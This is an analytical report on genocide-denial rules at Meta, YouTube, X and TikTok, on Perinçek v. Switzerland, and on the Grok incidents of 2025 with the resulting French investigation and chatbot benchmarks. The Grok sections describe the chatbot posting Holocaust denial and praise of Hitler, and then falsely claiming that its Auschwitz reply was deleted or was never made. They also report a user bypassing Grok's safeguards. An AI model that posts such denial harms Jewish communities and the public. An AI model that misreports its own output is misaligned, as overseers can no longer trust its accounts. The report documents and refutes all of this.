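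Meta said it would implement the second recommendation in full and that it no longer uses automation to make up for the pandemic's shortage of reviewers. It had changed the system but kept the "COVID-19" label internally because replacing it would have been technically difficult. It conceded that its earlier answers to the Board could have been clearer.

That explanation addresses the Board's complaint about an outdated emergency measure, but if the system was no longer a response to the pandemic, Meta was routinely closing some appeals without human review. Meta also did not include in its response the list the Board had asked for, of each pandemic policy and the date it ended.

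Neither recommendation appears in the index of Meta's report on the second half of 2024, which suggests that Meta had closed both by then. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table updated on 7 August 2026, Meta calls a recommendation "complete" even if it has carried out only the part it agreed to. For the accuracy recommendation, Meta had agreed only to a private analysis for the Board.

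The Board has had limited success with similar requests. In the same 2024 report, Meta declined to track how common antisemitic content is, citing limited resources. The Board had also asked Meta to publish data on the accuracy of its hate speech enforcement, but Meta was still preparing that data to share with the Board confidentially. In July 2025 Meta began considering an annual check of how accurately it enforces its rules against veiled threats, and the August 2026 table still lists the idea as under assessment.

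Software may also still be closing appeals before a person sees them. The Board asked Meta to stop moderators from reviewing appeals against their own decisions, and to do so without closing more appeals automatically. Meta replied in January 2026 that it would assess whether the change was feasible.

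## Which genocides the rules cover

After Facebook banned Holocaust denial on 12 October 2020, its users could still deny other genocides. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook bans content denying Holocaust* (2020) pointed out the same day that the ban left out the Armenian and Rwandan genocides. Facebook confirmed this to Bloomberg but did not say why, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's new ban on Holocaust denial won't extend to other genocides* (2020).

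The facts of both genocides are well established. The Ottoman Empire killed as many as 1.5 million Armenians from 1915 onwards. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists murdered roughly 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi.

SiliconANGLE noted that Turkey, whose government denies the Armenian genocide, had the twelfth-largest number of Facebook users of any country. Facebook may have been protecting that market, but the article offers no evidence that it was. That motive also would not explain why Facebook omitted the Rwandan genocide, since denying it is a crime in Rwanda.

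### What four platforms forbid

Meta's rules still name only the Holocaust, while those of YouTube, TikTok and X cover a category of events. X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) mentions the Holocaust alongside school shootings, terrorist attacks and natural disasters. TikTok adopted its rule in January 2020, and a spokesman confirmed that it covered Holocaust denial, according to Entrepreneur's *TikTok Bans Holocaust Denial*.

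| Platform | Type of rule | What it forbids | Text checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Named event | "Holocaust denial", as a harmful stereotype | 25 November 2026 |
| YouTube | Open category | Denying or minimising a "well-documented, major violent event" | 25 July 2026 |
| X | Open category with conditions | Denying mass murder or another mass casualty event, if X can verify the event and the post has "abusive context" | 5 June 2026 (page dated March 2024) |
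| TikTok | Open category | Hateful conspiracy theories "denying well-documented violent events" | 2024 version, since replaced |

TikTok's wording may have changed, since new guidelines took effect in September 2025 and the company announced another version for 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026), which tracks such changes.

The open categories do not all protect the same people. Suppose a user writes, politely and without tagging anyone, that nobody massacred the Tutsi in 1994. YouTube's rule forbids this whatever the tone. Before removing the post, X would have to find an abusive context. It does not define that term, but it gives calling an event a "hoax" as an example of what it may remove. Meta has no clause on Rwanda, so a moderator would have to use a more general clause.

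Two of Meta's general rules might cover denial of other genocides. One forbids mocking the events or victims of hate crimes. The Oversight Board thought this rule covered most Holocaust denial even before Meta banned it, and by the same reasoning it should cover much denial of other genocides. The other rule forbids direct attacks on ethnic groups, but in the Two Buttons meme case, Facebook said that "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" was not a direct attack on Armenians.

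Meta also forbids attacks on ideas or beliefs associated with a protected group when the attacks are likely to contribute to imminent harm, intimidation or discrimination. It considers whether there is an election or a conflict, whether the group has recently suffered violence, and sometimes whether the speaker holds a position of authority. A politician's denial of a massacre during ethnic tension might qualify. But Meta applies this rule only with additional context, so an ordinary moderator is unlikely to remove a post under it.

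Outsiders can't easily tell how often platforms use an open category against denial of lesser-known genocides. California tried to require social media companies to report on certain categories of content, but X won a ruling that the requirement was unconstitutional, so TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026) omits those disclosures.

### Ways to choose the events

European countries' laws differ widely in which genocides they cover. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), a case about denial of the Armenian genocide, the European Court of Human Rights compared the laws in force at the time. Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom did not criminalise denial of any historical event. Germany, Austria and Belgium punished only denial of the Holocaust and Nazi crimes, while Poland and the Czech Republic also punished denial of communist crimes. Switzerland and Hungary were among those that punished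 denial of any genocide. North Macedonia's criminal code covers online denial of all genocides and war crimes, Global Voices reports.

A list of named events is the easiest rule for moderators to apply. They can learn the usual false claims about each event, and users can see what the rule covers. But someone has to decide what goes on the list, and leaving an event off can look like a judgment that its victims matter less. The company also has to revise the list after each new atrocity.

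A company could rely on court judgments instead of deciding for itself which genocides its rules cover. A Council of Europe protocol on online racism takes this approach. It asks states to criminalise online denial of genocides and crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal or a later international court has recognised in a final decision. The European Court of Human Rights noted that 24 of the Council's 47 members had ratified the protocol by 2015, and that three of those had opted out of its article on denial at least in part.

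The Holocaust meets this test, but only because the protocol includes crimes against humanity. The Nuremberg judges did not convict anyone of genocide, which was not yet a separate crime in international law. Rwanda meets it too, because a UN tribunal convicted the former mayor Jean-Paul Akayesu of genocide in 1998 and many others after him. So does Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys in July 1995. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled this genocide, and the International Court of Justice agreed in 2007.

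The Armenian genocide fails this test because no international tribunal tried those responsible. Ottoman courts-martial convicted several of them after the First World War and sentenced the former interior minister Talaat Pasha to death in his absence, but these were national courts. Everyone responsible is now dead, so no court can try them. A company using this test would allow denial of the Armenian genocide because of when it happened, however strong the evidence for it.

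Scholarly consensus covers all four events, but it is difficult to decide who should measure it. In *Perinçek*, a Swiss trial court heard six historians and a sociologist before convicting the defendant, and Switzerland's highest court found enough agreement, especially among historians. A moderator cannot hold a hearing like that for each post. A company could consult historians when it writes the rule, but it would then be giving its moderators a list of events again.

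Governments are worse judges of history than historians, particularly when their own country committed the crime. Turkey has prosecuted people for affirming the Armenian genocide. Its courts sentenced the lawyer and politician İbrahim Güçlü to a year in prison for remarks at a press conference, where he called the events genocide and also spoke about the Kurds. He served just over three months. The historian Taner Akçam faced several criminal investigations for newspaper articles defending Hrant Dink, the journalist assassinated in 2007. Prosecutors dropped all of the investigations. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for both men.

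A company can also misuse its power to decide which atrocities people may discuss. Entrepreneur reports that in 2019 The Guardian saw guidelines in which TikTok told its moderators to remove mentions of the Cambodian genocide and other subjects that could upset the Chinese government. TikTok said the guidelines were out of date. Those moderators were suppressing the history itself, which is worse than allowing people to deny it.

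Meta instead considers whether denial expresses hatred of a group today. According to Jewish Insider (2026), Meta's content policy director said that the company removes Holocaust denial because it is antisemitic, not because it is false. This fits with Meta's decision to list denial among harmful stereotypes. Under this test, Meta needs evidence about how people use denial now as well as about the past.

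Whether denial meets this test can depend on the country. The false claim that Armenians invented their genocide is more threatening in Istanbul, where Dink was murdered, than in a town with no Turkish or Armenian residents. The Court had to decide how much this difference matters.

### Perinçek v. Switzerland

Doğu Perinçek, the chairman of a small Turkish party, spoke at three public events in Switzerland in 2005. He called the Armenian genocide an "international lie" invented by the imperialist powers to divide the Ottoman Empire. He acknowledged massacres but described them as a battle between peoples, in which the Turks were defending their homeland. In fact, the Ottoman authorities organised the deportation and killing of Armenian civilians.

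A court in Lausanne convicted him in 2007 under a law against denying any genocide. It fined him 3,000 Swiss francs, added a suspended fine of 9,000 francs and ordered him to pay 1,000 francs to an Armenian association. On 15 October 2015, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to seven that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

The Court weighed Perinçek's freedom of speech against the Armenians' right to respect for their dignity and identity. It found that he had blamed "imperialists" more than Armenians and had not called for hatred. He spoke some ninety years after the massacres, in a country with no direct link to them and no sign of serious tension between Turks and Armenians. The Court did not decide whether the Ottoman Empire had committed genocide, or whether states may ever punish genocide denial.

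The Court also criticised the Swiss judges for leaving it unclear whether Perinçek's offence was contradicting the legal definition of genocide or only contradicting the prevailing opinion in Switzerland. The Court said that contradicting prevailing opinion could not be a crime in a democracy.

The Court had repeatedly accepted convictions for Holocaust denial, so it had to explain why the Armenian case was different. It said that states may punish Holocaust denial mainly because denial in the countries concerned, including Germany, Austria, France and Belgium, always implies antisemitism and hostility to democracy, and less because the Holocaust is a clearly established fact. The Court thought that states which had committed or abetted Nazi crimes might have a special moral duty to reject them. In the Armenian case, it would not presume hatred and did not find enough evidence of it.

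The lower chamber, which ruled the same way in 2013, had doubted that there was a general consensus on calling the events genocide. This difference from the Grand Chamber's reasoning is important for choosing which events to cover, although Verfassungsblog's *Perinçek v. Switzerland* describes it as minor. A platform following the lower chamber would ask historians which events are beyond dispute. A platform following the Grand Chamber would ask who is denying an event, where, and what effect the denial has.

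Seven dissenting judges called the Armenian genocide a "clearly established historical fact". They thought Perinçek had insulted a whole people by presenting the killings almost as self-defence. They warned that if geographical distance counted, Europeans would be almost entirely free to deny the genocides in Rwanda and Cambodia. They also asked whether Holocaust denial would become acceptable in twenty or thirty years if the passage of time counted.

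Judge Angelika Nußberger voted with the majority but also rejected its explanation of why the Holocaust is different, so only nine of the 17 judges accepted that explanation. She thought any society may choose to protect the memory of genocide victims, wherever and whenever the crime took place. She objected to the Swiss law because it did not make clear which events it covered. German, Austrian and Belgian law named the Nazi regime, so people knew what they could not deny.

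The dissenters are right that distance is a weak reason to disregard an insult. But the majority had a stronger argument. It accepted that Armenians in Turkey faced hostility, but saw no reason to think that convicting Perinçek in Switzerland made them safer.

Several of these facts would differ on a social network. Perinçek addressed like-minded supporters at three events, so the Court expected his speeches to have little impact. Facebook can show the same speech to Armenians in Istanbul, and removing it would affect what they see. The Court also accepted that denial might seriously harm a group's dignity if it was especially virulent and impossible to ignore. It cited a case about people who left homophobic leaflets in pupils' lockers. A feed that recommends denial to users who never searched for it is closer to that case than a political rally is.

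Deleting a post is also much milder than a criminal conviction, which the Court counted heavily against Switzerland. Meta could therefore remove a speech like Perinçek's without contradicting the judgment, which does not bind Meta. Meta would still need a reason to treat the speech as an attack.

### Disputing the label and denying the killings

The Court gave weight to the fact that Perinçek disputed the word "genocide" but not the massacres and deportations. Under the UN's 1948 Genocide Convention, killing is genocide only if the perpetrators intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, so people who accept that the killings happened but reject the label are usually disputing the intent.

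Statements that dispute the Srebrenica genocide take different forms. A user who writes that no massacre took place there denies the event. One who writes that the dead were soldiers killed in battle falsifies it, because Bosnian Serb forces executed thousands of prisoners. A third may accept that these forces murdered 8,000 men and boys but call it a terrible crime rather than genocide, although two international courts have found that it was genocide.

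Many Serb politicians make the third claim, and survivors have good reason to hear it as denial. But a legal scholar might accept every fact in the judgments and still question whether killing the men of one town proves an intent to destroy part of a people. X would probably leave both statements up, because neither speaker denies that mass murder took place. YouTube might decide that the politician was minimising the crime, but it would need more evidence than the politician's rejection of the label "genocide".

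The European Court has not applied this distinction consistently. In an earlier case, it rejected a complaint from a man named Witzsch. German courts had punished him for denying only that Hitler and the Nazi party planned and organised the mass killing of Jews, which they did. IHRA also counts denying the intent behind the Holocaust as denial. The Court's different treatment of Witzsch and Perinçek makes sense only if, as it held, Holocaust denial always carries a hatred that the Court could not presume in Perinçek's case.

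Bosnia's law was meant to be more precise. Valentin Inzko, then the international official overseeing the country's peace agreement, imposed it in July 2021. It bans denial of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, with a penalty of six months to five years in prison. Prosecutors must show that a final court judgment established the crime and that the denial was likely to incite violence or hatred, neither of which Swiss law required. Bosnian Serb leaders rejected the ban.

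People can look up the judgments to learn which crimes Bosnia's law forbids them to deny, and this would largely answer Nußberger's objection. The law also includes crimes against humanity and war crimes, so it covers killings that people could deny under a law limited to genocide. For example, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not find that Bosnian Serb leaders committed genocide in other parts of Bosnia in 1992, but it convicted them of murder and persecution there.

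On 23 May 2024, the UN General Assembly also condemned denial of the Srebrenica genocide, in a resolution that made 11 July an international day of remembrance. The vote was 84 to 19, with 68 abstentions, whereas the Assembly had adopted its 2022 resolution on Holocaust denial without a vote. A platform that waited for governments to agree might never cover Srebrenica, even though the legal findings are clear.

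The question is harder when judges have not yet ruled. Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya at the International Court of Justice in 2019, and South Africa accused Israel of genocide in Gaza in 2023. Myanmar and Israel reject the charge. These cases can take more than a decade. Bosnia sued Serbia in 1993 and got its judgment in 2007.

While such a case continues, a company that forbids users either to use the label "genocide" or to dispute it has in effect decided the case before the judges. But the company doesn't need a verdict to deal with false claims about documented killings. UN investigators found that Myanmar's army killed Rohingya civilians and burned their villages in 2017. A user who writes that these attacks did not amount to genocide is taking a position that Myanmar's lawyers have argued in court, but one who writes that the army never harmed a Rohingya civilian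 is denying a well-documented event.

YouTube's and X's wording suits this situation because it concerns events, not their legal classification. The companies must still decide what is well documented during a war, when casualty figures change and outside investigators may be unable to reach the area. Moderators can reasonably leave up posts that question a particular strike or a provisional death toll while removing claims that the victims are all actors.

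### Whether the Holocaust needs its own rule

The main argument for a separate rule on Holocaust denial is that deniers usually accuse Jews of inventing the genocide. A platform can therefore reasonably treat even a politely worded denial as an attack on Jews, without investigating each author.

There is also a practical argument for a narrow rule. Meta has had trouble enforcing even its ban on Holocaust denial, and a rule against denying any genocide would require moderators to recognise false claims about many more events in many more languages. They might remove honest arguments about a massacre they had never heard of. A narrow rule limits that risk and keeps the company out of disputes it is poorly equipped to settle.

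Critics replied that these arguments do not justify a rule about only one genocide. Inverse's *Facebook finally banned Holocaust denial but other genocides are fine* asked how Facebook could class Holocaust denial as hate speech but allow people to play down the Rwandan genocide. *Facebook has banned Holocaust denial but what about other genocides*, an opinion piece in the American Jewish newspaper The Forward, urged Jews to demand a ban on denying the Armenian genocide too. It argued that this denial had helped to convince Germany that it could get away with murdering the Jews. This claim is difficult to prove, but the argument for equal treatment does not depend on it.

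Denial of other genocides often works like Holocaust denial. Someone who says that nobody massacred the Tutsi is calling the survivors liars, just as Holocaust deniers do. YouTube accounts for this by protecting the victims of major violent events and their relatives. The Future of Free Speech (2023) observed that YouTube's 2019 rule did not require the victims to belong to a protected group.

The practical argument is also weak for Rwanda and Srebrenica. Tribunals have documented both crimes in detail, so Meta could name them without settling any historical dispute. It would need moderators who know the languages and the usual false claims, but it already needs them to enforce its other hate speech rules in those regions.

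The Armenian genocide is a harder case for a company that relies on court judgments, although historians have settled the main facts. Meta could forbid posts that deny the massacres and deportations, or that say the Armenians deserved them, and leave up posts that dispute only the word "genocide". Many Armenians would find that inadequate, because the Turkish government's denial has long centred on that word. But the rule would protect them from the most direct attacks, and Meta's moderators would not have to decide whether each person who questions the label is denying the genocide or making a legal argument.

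## Grok in 2025 and 2026: a chatbot that wrote denial itself

Meta and YouTube had to judge posts that users wrote, but in 2025 the chatbot Grok posted falsehoods about the Holocaust on X from its own account. Elon Musk owns X, and his AI company, xAI, built Grok and connected it to the network. Anyone on X can tag Grok in a discussion, and it replies in public. Corbet (2026) reported in *Paris prosecutors raid X offices* that Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, announced in February 2026 that it had acquired xAI. xAI is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

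### May 2025: doubt about the death toll

In May 2025 a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis killed in the Second World War. Grok answered six million but said it was "sceptical of these figures" because people might have manipulated them for political purposes. *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) describes the exchange. Historians have established the death toll of nearly six million from Nazi records, population data and much other evidence.

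This answer states the number correctly, but its second half falsely suggests that the figure may be propaganda. A moderator who checked only the number would have missed that. Meta's definition of denial would cover the answer because it includes casting doubt on the number of victims.

On 15 May xAI announced that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation the day before. Grok had been bringing up the false claim of a genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten checks on changes to them and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

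Grok later posted that the same "unauthorised change" had caused it to express doubt about the Holocaust. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien attribute this explanation to the chatbot, whereas a video report by Euronews attributes it to Musk. The source matters because Musk could have asked his engineers what happened, while a chatbot usually has no record of what its developers changed. When asked about its own mistake, it produces a plausible explanation, often from news coverage. The company confirmed the unauthorised change. Given the timing, the change probably led to the Holocaust answer, but that is less certain.

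### July 2025: praise of Hitler

In early July Musk announced an update to Grok and promised better answers. Shortly afterwards Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler", according to heise's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok*.

The best-known exchange began with a post from a fake profile named "Cindy Steinberg". Grok mocked the surname as Jewish. The Jewish Chronicle (2025) reports that when a user asked which historical figure would best deal with such "anti-white hate", Grok named Adolf Hitler and wrote that he would "act decisively".

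Grok's answer recommended Hitler because of what he did to the Jews and did not dispute that he did it, so it was not denial. IHRA treats presenting the Holocaust as a good thing as distortion. Training a model only to get the history right would not have prevented this answer, because it contained no mistaken date or death toll.

xAI deleted posts, temporarily deactivated the account and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That may explain why Grok gave a loaded question the answer it invited, but it does not explain the incident in May, when the user had asked a neutral question.

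xAI apologised on 12 July and gave a fuller explanation. It said that an update to the software around the language model had been live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. As a result, Grok had repeated the extremist views of users in the same thread. xAI said it had removed the old code.

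Experts who spoke to PolitiFact suspected that Grok's training had also played a part. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, the journalism organisation that owns PolitiFact, pointed out that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, which contain a lot of misinformation. He also said that chatbots are extremely sensitive to changes in their instructions.

These explanations are compatible. A change of instructions explains why the problem started and stopped suddenly, but instructions to match a user's tone can only bring out language the model has already learned. xAI's account is specific and fits the timing, though the company is the only source for it. The role of the training data is still a guess.

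### November 2025: the gas chambers at Auschwitz

On 17 November 2025, several people asked Grok questions beneath a post by a French neo-Nazi convicted of Holocaust denial. One asked whether the gas chambers had originally been disinfection rooms. According to Euronews, this account also spread antisemitic claims and praised Hitler.

Grok falsely claimed in a French reply that the plans of the Auschwitz crematoria showed rooms built for disinfection against typhus, and that the cyanide traces there were too small for repeated killings. It attributed continued belief in the gas chambers to restrictive laws, one-sided teaching and a cultural taboo.

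All of this is false. The SS murdered more than a million people at Auschwitz, most of them Jews, and killed most of its victims in gas chambers. Zyklon B was a pesticide that released hydrogen cyanide. The SS used it at the camp both to delouse clothing and to kill people, and deniers exploit the delousing to dispute the killing. The Auschwitz Memorial, the museum at the site of the camp, answered the claims with evidence including the SS's own records.

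| False claim in Grok's reply | Documented fact |
|---|---|
| The crematoria contained disinfection rooms, not gas chambers. | The SS disinfected clothing in other, simpler rooms. It listed every disinfection room in the camp complex on 30 July 1943 and did not include the gas chambers. |
| The ventilation was suited to disinfection. | The SS used ventilation to clear the poison quickly after each mass killing. Plans of some of the buildings also show openings for Zyklon B, lifts for corpses and large ovens. |
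| The cyanide traces are too small for repeated killings. | No serious historical or forensic study has found that the traces contradict the killings. |
| Laws and taboos keep the story alive. | SS documents, tens of thousands of witness accounts and photographs taken by the camp resistance prove the killings. |

The argument about cyanide comes largely from Fred Leuchter, an American who falsely claimed to be an engineer and illegally took samples from the ruins. The manager of the laboratory that tested the samples later said that Leuchter's method made the results effectively meaningless. Cyanide stays near the surface of a wall, and Leuchter had supplied thick lumps that diluted it. Killing lice also takes far more cyanide, over a much longer time, than killing people, so the delousing rooms have heavier traces.

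Grok's reply was wrong in a more elaborate way than its answer in May. It used technical language and included a true claim, that the SS did use Zyklon B against typhus. A reader who knew little about Auschwitz could easily have mistaken it for an expert's conclusion.

### How long the reply stayed up, and why it appeared

The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’* reports that the reply was still visible at 18:00 GMT on Wednesday 19 November, two days after Grok posted it, and had a million views. The Jewish Chronicle says it stayed up for three days. By comparison, the Squidward meme stayed on Instagram for more than three years and got fewer than 500 views.

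In answer to another user, Grok wrote in German that the claim was false. It attributed the claim to a "glitch" caused by unfiltered training data and said, falsely, that the reply had been "immediately deleted". In other answers, Grok wrote that it had never made the claim. Its explanation about the training data therefore deserves little weight, even though it is plausible.

X added no clarification to Grok's corrections, and neither X nor xAI immediately answered questions from the Associated Press. On Friday 21 November the agency asked Grok about Auschwitz and got answers that appeared accurate. This is encouraging but does not show that xAI had fixed anything, because Grok might have answered the same questions correctly on the Monday if someone had asked them outside a neo-Nazi's thread.

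The cause could have been the leading question, the earlier posts in the thread, denialist material in the training data, a web search that returned such material, or a combination of these. xAI could investigate by asking the same model the same question with and without the earlier posts, then repeating the test with different instructions. Outsiders cannot do this reliably because they don't know exactly what text the model received or which version of it replied.

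### A conversation and a publication

Grok's reply was part of a conversation because it answered one person's question in that person's language, and the wording of the question probably influenced it. It was also a publication because it appeared under Grok's name on a public network, where anyone could read, share or screenshot it.

In a private chat, the same answer would have misled one user, who could have challenged it and received a correction in the next message. On X, the corrections were separate posts, at least one in another language, and many people who saw the original probably never saw them. Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 questions about the Holocaust and writes denial in ten of the answers. About ten people read denial if all the conversations are private, but a million may read it if one of those answers spreads on a social network.

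The public setting also gave the reply some authority. Irish Legal News' *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot investigated for Holocaust denial* notes that Musk had encouraged people on X to use Grok to check facts. Readers could therefore take its answer as a ruling in favour of the neo-Nazi, rather than as agreement from one more supporter in the thread.

Grok's reply was a post on X, so X's rules also applied to it. The Auschwitz Memorial publicly reminded Grok's account that X forbids Holocaust denial. X could have stopped the reply when the model generated it or removed it when people complained, but its moderation took days.

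Grok could have given the same documented facts to a neo-Nazi and a pupil, so it did not need to work out why the user was asking.

### The French investigation

Holocaust denial is a crime in France under the Gayssot Act. Several ministers called Grok's posts "manifestly illicit" and reported them to the Paris prosecutor, as French officials must when they learn of a possible crime. The authorities also alerted the national police platform for illegal online content and France's digital regulator, according to the Associated Press.

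The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights organisation, and the anti-racist group SOS Racisme announced a joint criminal complaint on 20 November. *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (LDH and SOS Racisme, 2025) called the denial predictable and blamed X's algorithms and lack of moderation. X's moderation may explain why the reply stayed up, but the groups offered no evidence that the algorithms that rank users' posts caused Grok to write it.

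The prosecutor's office had already opened an investigation in January 2025, after two reports, one from a member of parliament, about possible manipulation of X's algorithm. In November it added Grok's denial to the case and said it would examine how the AI worked. The investigation may be the best chance of learning what caused the reply, since investigators can seek records that journalists and researchers cannot obtain.

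On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's French offices in the presence of officers from Europol, the EU's police agency. In a statement that day, the Paris prosecutor's office listed denial of crimes against humanity among the suspected offences (Parquet de Paris, 2026). By then the case also covered sexual deepfakes, which other authorities were investigating separately. LDH welcomed the search in *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026), while X called it "politicized" and "abusive".

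The prosecutor's office invited Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither came. *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026) reports that Musk denied the allegations and called the investigation politically motivated. Prosecutors could not treat his absence as an offence, because people may refuse this kind of interview or leave it at any time. *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (Reuters, 2026) explains that the investigation can continue without his testimony.

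On 6 May the prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers, and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings, under formal investigation. Judges take this step when there is serious or consistent evidence that someone took part in an offence. It is not a finding of guilt. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

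In a book scheduled for publication on 2 September, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, repeated the call to place Musk under formal investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk*). The judges do not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026, and no court has ruled on whether anyone is criminally responsible for Grok's reply.

### Who is the author of a chatbot's denial?

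Grok cannot be a defendant because French law does not treat software as a person. The prosecutors therefore have to connect its output to a human being or a company.

Descriptions of the offence leave unclear who committed the denial. In May the Parquet de Paris called it denial of a crime against humanity "facilitated by" Grok, as if the chatbot were a tool that someone had used. *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (Davies, 2026) describes the allegation as complicity in denial by Grok. Complicity normally means helping another person commit an offence, and it is unclear who that person would be here.

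The user who asked the question could be considered the author. This would be obvious if the user had typed out a denialist paragraph and told Grok to repeat it. In November, though, the user asked a leading question, and Grok supplied the supposed evidence about building plans and cyanide. xAI has tried to hold a user responsible in another context. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that the company sued someone it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. The argument for holding the user responsible is much weaker when the user has only asked a question.

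X could argue that it only hosted the reply. Under French and EU law, a company that stores other people's posts is generally not liable for an illegal post until it learns about it, and must then act promptly. In December 2025 a Paris court applied these rules to the streaming service Kick. It ordered Kick to remove certain violent videos as soon as it became aware of them, with a penalty of 10,000 euros for each failure, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

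If the same rules covered Grok's reply, the case would depend on when X learned of the reply and how quickly it acted. X might have a reasonable defence if it deleted the reply within a day or so of the first complaint. But the rules protect companies that store material supplied by someone else. Grok belonged to the same corporate group as X, and no outside user wrote its answer.

In August 2026, *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) relayed unconfirmed reports that French magistrates wanted to treat X as a co-author of offences committed by its users. This would break with the long-standing principle that a platform is not the author of what its users post. Prosecutors don't need to break with that principle in Grok's case, because they can argue that it never covered a company's own chatbot.

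xAI is the most natural candidate for authorship. It trained the model, wrote its instructions and let it post without human approval. But no employee chose the sentence about disinfection or read it before it appeared, and French criminal law usually requires intent for an offence of this kind. Prosecutors say experts told them that safeguards could have prevented Grok's hateful output, and xAI had already had warnings in May and July. This is good evidence of carelessness. It is weaker evidence that anyone at xAI meant to deny the Holocaust. Knowledge would be easier to prove for the period after the complaints, when the reply was still online.

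The case against individual executives has another difficulty. The prosecutors summoned Musk as the person who ran X in practice and Yaccarino as its legal manager at the time of the alleged offences, but Yaccarino left in July 2025, four months before the reply about Auschwitz. She could have been responsible for other matters in the investigation, but it is hard to see how she could be responsible for that post.

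A French law of 1982 sets out who is liable for denial and other press offences committed online. If someone fixed the message before it reached the public, the director of the publication is liable as the main offender. Otherwise the author is liable, or the producer of the service if there is no author to prosecute. Parliament wrote these rules for people who broadcast or published other people's words. A court would have to decide whether a reply that software generates and posts within seconds was fixed in advance. If it was not, the court might be able to convict a producer without ruling that a machine can be an author.

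## What tests find when chatbots are asked about the Holocaust

Grok's false reply about Auschwitz was one answer to one leading question, so it can't show how often chatbots write denial. To measure that, researchers give several models hundreds or thousands of prompts and grade the answers. In tests published since 2025, leading models mostly rejected Holocaust denial when asked about it directly. They did worse when given a hateful document to summarise, and many complied when told to argue for a falsehood.

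### Direct questions

The ADL's *Generating Hate*, released in March 2025, tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama on 86 statements about the Holocaust, Jews, Israel and conspiracy theories. The models had to pick a letter on a four-step scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Researchers collected 34,400 responses and scored them from 1 to 4, where 4 meant the least bias.

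The Holocaust statements got the best scores of any category. Most models averaged 3.8 or 3.9, while Llama averaged 3.3. Llama's average is hard to interpret because very different sets of answers could produce it. A model would score 3.3 if it "somewhat" disagreed with false statements 70% of the time and strongly disagreed the rest of the time. A far worse model, which strongly agreed with false statements 23% of the time and strongly disagreed 77% of the time, would get almost the same score.

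The researchers also asked for "the most likely answer" and told the models to explain as little as possible. This wording might lead a model to predict what most people would say. The test shows whether a model identifies a false claim, but not what it would write to a pupil who asked about the gas chambers.

General questions about the Holocaust may be the easiest for chatbots to answer accurately. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) examined what ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard wrote about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. Their answers about particular episodes of the Holocaust were less accurate than their general answers, especially when the episode was little known. Those versions are long out of date, but newer models may have a milder form of this weakness, since far more has been written about Auschwitz than about a massacre in a small town.

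### Summaries and talking points

The ADL used a wider range of tasks for its AI Index, which it announced in *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). Between August and October 2025, its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models. They used survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and images. Human and AI evaluators assessed the answers.

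JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* gives the overall scores out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21. Holocaust denial is only one of the 37 topics these scores cover, according to Jewish Louisville's *You can’t always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism*. The models were generally better at refuting denial than at refuting extremist material. They did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries.

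In one task, researchers asked the models to summarise an article that denied the Holocaust and to provide talking points in support of it. JNS reports that a model scored higher if it refused and explained why. The task combines two requests that call for different responses. A historian or moderator may need the summary, which restates existing text, but the talking points would be new propaganda. A good model could summarise the article accurately, point out that its claims are false and decline to write the talking points. A test that rewards refusing the whole task does not distinguish this model from one that also refuses historians.

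### Softened history

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested models separately on neutral requests and on requests from users who want the false version of an event. They collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual summary and a summary of the distorted account that a government or movement promotes. They turned every event into 11 writing tasks, including a fact check, a museum label and a social media post, and gave the 5,500 prompts to five mid-sized models. Three judge models then voted on whether each answer was closer to the factual summary.

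On neutral prompts, the share of answers that failed this test ranged from 10.6% for Grok-3-mini to 31.6% for Mistral-7B. Answers about events in Germany failed 11.4% of the time. The benchmark leaves out Turkey, so it does not cover Turkey's denial of the Armenian genocide.

The judges gave their worst grade, for presenting the false account as true, to only 0.8% to 4.2% of the failed answers. That is roughly one in 1,000 of all answers for GPT-4.1-mini and one in 75 for Mistral-7B.

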